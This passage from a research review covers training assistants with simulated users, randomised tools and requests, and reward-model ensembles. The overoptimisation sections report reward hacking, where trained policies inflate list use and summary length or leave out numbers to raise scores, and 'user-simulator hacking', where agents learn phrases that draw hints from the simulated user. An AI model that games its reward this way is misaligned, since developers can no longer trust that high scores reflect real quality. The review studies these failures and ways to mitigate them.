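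The personas helped only slightly. The persona-trained assistant did much better on WildBench than the one trained on plain role-play, but most of that improvement came from the real openings. Adding personas to real openings raised the share of satisfied requirements from 56.6% to 57.7%, and the assistant trained with both had a win rate of 51.0% against the one trained with real openings alone, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The benefit was clearer in tests with fine-tuned simulators, at about two points.

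There were only four personas: the default user, one who asks questions the assistant can't answer, one who is impatient, and one who misspells about one word in five. The same language model played all of them, so the simulated users could share habits that no description mentioned. For example, role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned one usually stopped when the real user had.

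These results show that a developer can vary the traits listed in a prompt and still leave out much of what real users do. Better personas might bring a larger benefit.

### Randomised typing errors and tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomisation to an assistant's software tools as well as to the user's messages. They took 199 single-turn requests, each with a correct tool to call, and altered them in 22 ways. Some alterations added typing errors or rephrased the request. Others added a distracting tool with the same name as the correct one, gave tools misleading names or descriptions, or made the first call fail with an error such as a timeout.

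They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 altered examples and compared it with a public model trained by the same method on clean ones. The training examples included every kind of alteration except failed calls. Both models were right on about 64% of unaltered requests, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost on altered ones.

| Alteration in the test | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
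|---|---|---|
| Noisy requests and reworded descriptions | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Distracting tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Failed calls | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Only the improvements in the last two rows are significant, and neither row concerns users. Only the first row does, and two of its four alterations reword the tools' documentation instead of the request. All 21 models in the benchmark lost less than 5 points to this kind of noise, so randomisation had little to improve. Requests in an unexpected language can do more harm, as GPT-5's errors with Chinese showed.

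Randomisation improved how the model handled failed calls, even though training never included them. The model trained on clean examples often gave up after an error and told the user to try again later. The model trained with randomisation gave up less often, and total failures fell from 808 to 702, although it made more wrong calls. Randomisation can therefore teach a general habit, in this case persistence, that helps with new problems. But each request was a single message, so the experiment didn't test how the model handles a user who changes their mind, objects or leaves.

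### Difficult users

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated customers who make the conversation harder while still giving the agent everything it needs. They based four kinds of behaviour on marketing research and recorded chats:

- Some customers ask for services that the agent's tools don't offer, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
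- Some digress into small talk and complain if the agent ignores it.
- Some become angry after a failure or a delay, and stay sarcastic afterwards.
- Some send very short messages or press "send" halfway through a sentence.

A prompt alone did not produce these behaviours convincingly, so Shim and colleagues used separate language-model calls to write the digressions and outbursts, and another to track which parts of the request the customer had already communicated. If the customer tries to leave early, the program makes them supply the rest, so failures are less likely to result from missing information.

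One study tested five agents on travel and restaurant bookings and on τ-bench. Averaged over the agents and both benchmarks, digressions cut the success rate by 29% relative to cooperative customers, incomplete messages by about 18%, unavailable services by 12% and impatience by 11%. Agents that faced angry customers apologised more, which used up some of the 30 steps they had for the task. This limit makes digressions and apologies harm the success rate more, and a real service might allow more time.

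Shim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to imitate a stronger agent's successful booking conversations. The customers in those conversations were either cooperative or an equal mixture of the four difficult kinds. The table gives the trained agent's success rates.

| Simulated customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on difficult customers |
|---|---|---|
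| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digresses | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

This agent improved with difficult customers without getting worse with cooperative ones, whereas the Laikago robot lost speed after randomised training. Most of the gain came from learning to handle unavailable services. But the test used the same simulator that had produced the training conversations. Such a test can be misleading, since the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained on plain role-play also did very well with the simulated user it had trained with.

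No real customers used these agents. Nine people judged the simulator more realistic than a prompt-only version about 70% of the time, but this doesn't show that it behaved like an actual customer.

The prompt-only customers were also easier to serve. When customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of booking tasks if a prompt alone produced the behaviour, and 76.1% with the full simulator. Suh and colleagues based their personas on the same four kinds of behaviour but implemented them only with prompts, so their assistant may have had less practice with difficult users than the persona descriptions suggest.

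Shim and colleagues' method is closer to domain randomisation than to adversarial training, because it fixes the difficult behaviours in advance and doesn't search for messages that make this particular agent fail. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) use "adversarial" in yet another sense in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*. A second network learns to distinguish simulated behaviour from recorded human behaviour, and the simulator learns to imitate people well enough to fool it. The aim is to make simulated users realistic and varied, not to make the assistant fail.

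A chat version of GOAT would search for difficult users among those that a model fine-tuned on real messages can imitate. The designer would again have to decide how unusual a user may be. A reward for making the assistant fail could produce a simulated customer who refuses to say what they want.

### Simulated users that rate the assistant

In Suh and colleagues' loop, the simulated user writes messages and separate judges supply the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) has the simulator do both. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply. The assessment includes a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instructions, and whether the user is critical, pleased or neutral. The rating can serve as the reward.

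WildChat doesn't record what users were thinking, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the assessments from the conversations. Gemini labelled about 14% of users' reactions as criticism and 1.3% as praise. They then fine-tuned simulators to produce both the assessments and the users' messages.

The simulators' ratings were checked against 909 conversations that real users had rated. The smallest fine-tuned simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only prompted. Larger fine-tuned simulators did no better than about 0.40, so the simulated ratings contain some information about users' opinions but miss much of it.

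Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in five ways and tested each version on WildBench. All five methods used real opening messages and a 4-billion-parameter simulator.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's ratings | 40.5% |
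| Fine-tuned on messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and assessments | Simulator's ratings | 41.4% |

Training made a large difference, but the choice of simulator made very little. With a separate judge, the fine-tuned simulator was only 0.8 points better than the prompted one. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with an assistant of the same size, the difference was 5.1 points. Naous and colleagues regard their findings as consistent with the earlier ones. The direction is the same, but the new findings are much weaker evidence for fine-tuning. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and rewarded individual replies instead of whole conversations, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

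The more certain benefit of dropping the separate judge is that it cut training computation by more than half. But it also means that a single model supplies both the user's behaviour and the reward, so no independent judge checks an assistant that learns to get high rewards from the simulator. Naous and colleagues did not test the trained assistants with people.

### Realism scores and usefulness for training

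Suh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with UserLM-8B's low score on the User-Sim Index, because their best assistant was trained against a simulator that, like UserLM-8B, was fine-tuned on real users' messages.

The tasks explain much of the difference. For the index, a simulator had to follow a customer's detailed script. In open-ended chat, it needs only a short summary of the user's aim, and the conversations resemble those it was trained on. Suh and colleagues expect that their simulator would struggle with τ-bench's long instructions.

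The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, whereas Suh and colleagues measured how good an assistant became after training with one. The scores can diverge because some differences between a simulator and people, such as shorter words, may hardly affect what an assistant learns, while others, such as never ending a conversation, may affect it a lot.

Suh and colleagues looked for this divergence in their own simulators using nine measures of realism. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on six, including message length, typing errors and when to stop. Neither kind of simulator had a clear advantage on the other three, which included average word length and capitalisation. Only some of the measures ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as the quality of the assistants trained with them.

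Similar results exist for older dialogue systems. A Cambridge dissertation supervised by Keizer, *Building a conversational user simulator*, compared a simulator trained adversarially with one trained to maximise the probability of the recorded behaviour. The adversarial simulator did worse on direct measures of accuracy but produced better dialogue policies, at least when tested with other simulators. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) also tested policies with real users. Policies trained on a simulator learned from recorded conversations did better with real users than policies trained on a simulator with hand-written rules.

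It remains unclear whether simulators learned from data help because they are realistic or because they are varied, as with Carroll and colleagues' behaviour-cloned cooking partners. Messages from Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator left out information and were often ambiguous, so they may have exposed the assistant to a wider range of situations than the role-players did. Their experiment didn't include a simulator with equally varied but unrealistic messages, which would help to separate the two explanations.

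The simulator can also become less realistic during training. The fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an improving assistant will write replies unlike those models' replies. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained on short conversations has less opportunity to learn that asking a question now can save the user trouble later.

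## Ensembles of user simulators and preference models

Developers can combine several models of people, either to play different users during training or to judge how much users would like each reply. Suh and colleagues used a small ensemble of judges, but trained each assistant with only one simulated user.

### Training with several simulated users

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, trained a system that helps customers find and book restaurants. They had seven user simulators, which are programs that play the customer. Three followed hand-written rules, and the other four had learned from recorded conversations, one of them a small GPT model. They trained the system with four of the seven and kept the other three for testing.

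Training with one simulator after another worked badly because the system forgot what it had learned. After training with two rule-based simulators, it succeeded in 93% of conversations with one of them, AgenR. After further training with two learned simulators, its success rate with AgenR fell to 47.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried pooling conversations to train a single new simulator, and choosing one of the four simulators at random for each conversation, which is domain randomisation over users.

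Their main method starts with random draws and then changes the probabilities:

1. For the first 40,000 conversations, the program draws each simulator equally often.
2. After that, it pauses every 2,000 conversations and tests the system in 200 conversations with each simulator j, which gives a success rate x̄ⱼ.
3. It computes new probabilities pⱼ from these rates and continues training.

The formula for step 3 is

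x̂ⱼ = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ), and pⱼ ∝ 1 / (x̂ⱼ − τ × min x̄),

where t counts the conversations so far, Tⱼ counts those with simulator j, min x̄ is the lowest success rate, and τ = 0.75. Suppose the system succeeds with one simulator 90% of the time and with another 60% of the time. Ignoring the square root, the harder simulator gets 75% of the conversations. With τ = 0 it would get 60%.

The square root comes from a standard algorithm for repeatedly choosing among uncertain options, where it directs more trials to options that have had few. Here it is in a denominator, so a rarely used simulator gets a lower probability instead. It probably helps by adding a similar amount to every success rate, which makes the probabilities more equal.

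| Simulated customers in training | Success with three unfamiliar simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences (AgenT) | 80.7% | 76% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences (AgenR) | 92.3% | 84% |
| Learned, template sentences | 72.3% | 34% |
| GPT | 81.8% | 58% |
| New simulator trained on pooled conversations | 91.3% | 90% |
| All four, equal probabilities | 93.4% | 92% |
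| All four, changing probabilities | 94.7% | 92% |

Five volunteers each held ten conversations with every system, so the gap between 92% and 84% is four conversations out of 50, which could easily be chance. The danger of relying on one badly chosen simulator is much clearer, because the system that succeeded in 99% of conversations with the simulator that trained it succeeded in only 34% with people. Changing the probabilities made training faster than keeping them equal, but brought no measurable benefit with people.

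An ensemble also gave little protection against a difficult customer it didn't contain. When Liu and colleagues left AgenR out of training, the ensemble-trained system succeeded with AgenR only about 55% of the time, compared with 54% for a system trained on AgenT alone.

### Language models in the user's role

Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first to train with several simulators at once, but *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Tang, Kulkarni and Yang, 2021) had already discussed training an agent with a varied set of learned user models. More recent work uses language models as the simulated users, and mostly shows why several simulators might be useful.

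*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrases that draw extra hints or favourable answers from the specific model simulating the user. Its experiments trained agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once with nearly predictable wording and once with more random wording, and then tested them with GPT-4.1 as the user. Training with the more predictable user could produce high rewards that hid a loss of robustness. The paper leaves training with users built on different language models to future work.

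A larger user simulator doesn't always train a better agent. In an exploratory study, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares two agents for the retail tasks of τ²-bench, one trained with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outperformed the other when tested with the customer model it had trained with, by 3.9 percentage points with the smaller customer model and 8.8 with the larger. Each agent was trained only once and tested on 34 tasks, and the ranking also depended on when training stopped.

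*MIMESIS* (2026) instead improves a single simulator. It trains the simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour, then uses it to train agents in eight environments. When tested with nine user models not used in training, these agents did better with every one than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. A good simulator can therefore produce an agent that works with unfamiliar simulators, though all nine test users were simulated.

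Each agent in these three studies trained with a single language model as its simulated user, so none of the studies repeats Liu and colleagues' experiment with current models.

### Reward models and overoptimisation

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which replies people will prefer. It receives a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. Developers train it on pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one, usually by assuming that

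P(reply 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The language model then trains to write replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the model alone, generates n replies and returns the one with the highest score.

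Both methods select for the reward model's mistakes as well as good replies. The score keeps rising, but people's opinion of the replies rises at first and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It has the same cause as the simulation optimisation bias in robotics.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k of several reward models:

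- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

An invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5 shows how the choice matters.

| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Confident wrong answer | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
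| Long list that misses the question | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks the wrong answer above the correct one because two models overrate the wrong answer. The minimum and the penalised mean rank the correct answer above the wrong one. But all three models overrate the list equally, so it ranks first under every rule.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one cautious score,

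r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ],

where the average runs over the reward models' scores and a smaller β means more caution. With a very large β this is the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. When the scores are close together, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. For the correct answer, the exact score is 5.69, almost the same as the penalised mean. For the wrong answer it is 4.09 instead of 3, so the variance penalty is too harsh when the models disagree strongly. With λ = 1, the wrong answer would score −1, lower than any of the three models scored it.

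### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label pairs of replies. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, varying only the random seed. In half of the experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree roughly that often.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. Using the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation, but using the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

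In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance considerably. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

In this experiment, the small models made errors because of their size, noisy labels and random seeds. A reward model may differ from people's preferences in ways unlike these errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference labels in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favourable conclusion.

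Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds. For each task, they then turned each language model into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed much more about replies from a policy trained against one of them, especially if the reward models came from different language models. The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five reward models built from one language model with ensembles of five built from separate ones.

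Preference labels determine only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so both scores can include an arbitrary constant that differs between reward models. The minimum across models then has no clear meaning, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps the scores near zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that, for summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built from separate pretrained models raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the ensemble's errors. When they used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

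They then found five habits that the trained policies had exaggerated despite the ensembles. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

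Every reward model in the ensemble gave these habits higher scores. The policy had moved far from the training data, and the models all extrapolated the same pattern that far out, much as the robot models in the earlier example all failed to account for the wheel slip.

### Cheaper ensembles and newer theory

Training several language models from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared model worked about as well as three full reward models, again with a larger reward model in place of people. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs that need less compute, including adding small trainable modules to a shared model and averaging the parameters of several reward models. All of these designs save compute by sharing most of the network, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this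 sharing is a disadvantage.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy's gains under a reward model carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough. It also derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges when its members come from separate training runs. But as with the robot models, a larger ensemble doesn't remove an error that all its members share.

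### How independent different language models are

An ensemble might do better if its members came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

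Kim and colleagues found that models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after adjustment for company and architecture. Replacing each member of an ensemble with a more accurate model may therefore make the ensemble less varied.

Random guessing is a low standard, because some wrong answers tempt people too. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to predicting a preference, and compared the ratings with human ones for 450 pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

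A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports ρ = 0.391 for nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten judges that chose the better of two replies, equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed did not remove the shared errors.

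Each added judge helps less than the one before, because the formula's value cannot exceed 1/ρ. At these correlations, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones in the first case and fewer than five in the second.

None of these studies measured how often simulated users share a mistake about people, but there are signs that they do. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which answers from different language models were much more alike than answers from different people. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, so averaging those simulators would have left much of the error in place.

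### What disagreement reveals about an unfamiliar user

When reward models give very different scores to the same reply, a developer can have a person review the reply, or train the assistant to ask the user a question before it continues. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and agreement is weak evidence that the models are right, as the list example shows.

Even large disagreements may predict errors poorly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained several reward models from one language model. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their error, and using it to choose which examples people should label worked no better than choosing at random. In Singh's study of a walking robot, by contrast, disagreement ranked the errors well but was far too small to indicate their size.

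Disagreement between reward models can completely miss uncertainty that comes from differences in what people want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates this variation in preferences from gaps in what the reward model has learned. Suppose half of all users want short answers and half want long ones. Reward models trained on plenty of data from both groups will all give the two kinds of answer the same score. These scores are right for users on average, but they don't predict what a new user wants.

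Simulated users can disagree because they represent real differences between people, such as when some prefer short answers and others long ones. Penalising this disagreement would push the assistant towards medium-length answers that may suit neither group. The assistant does better to ask the user which they prefer, or to work it out from their earlier messages.
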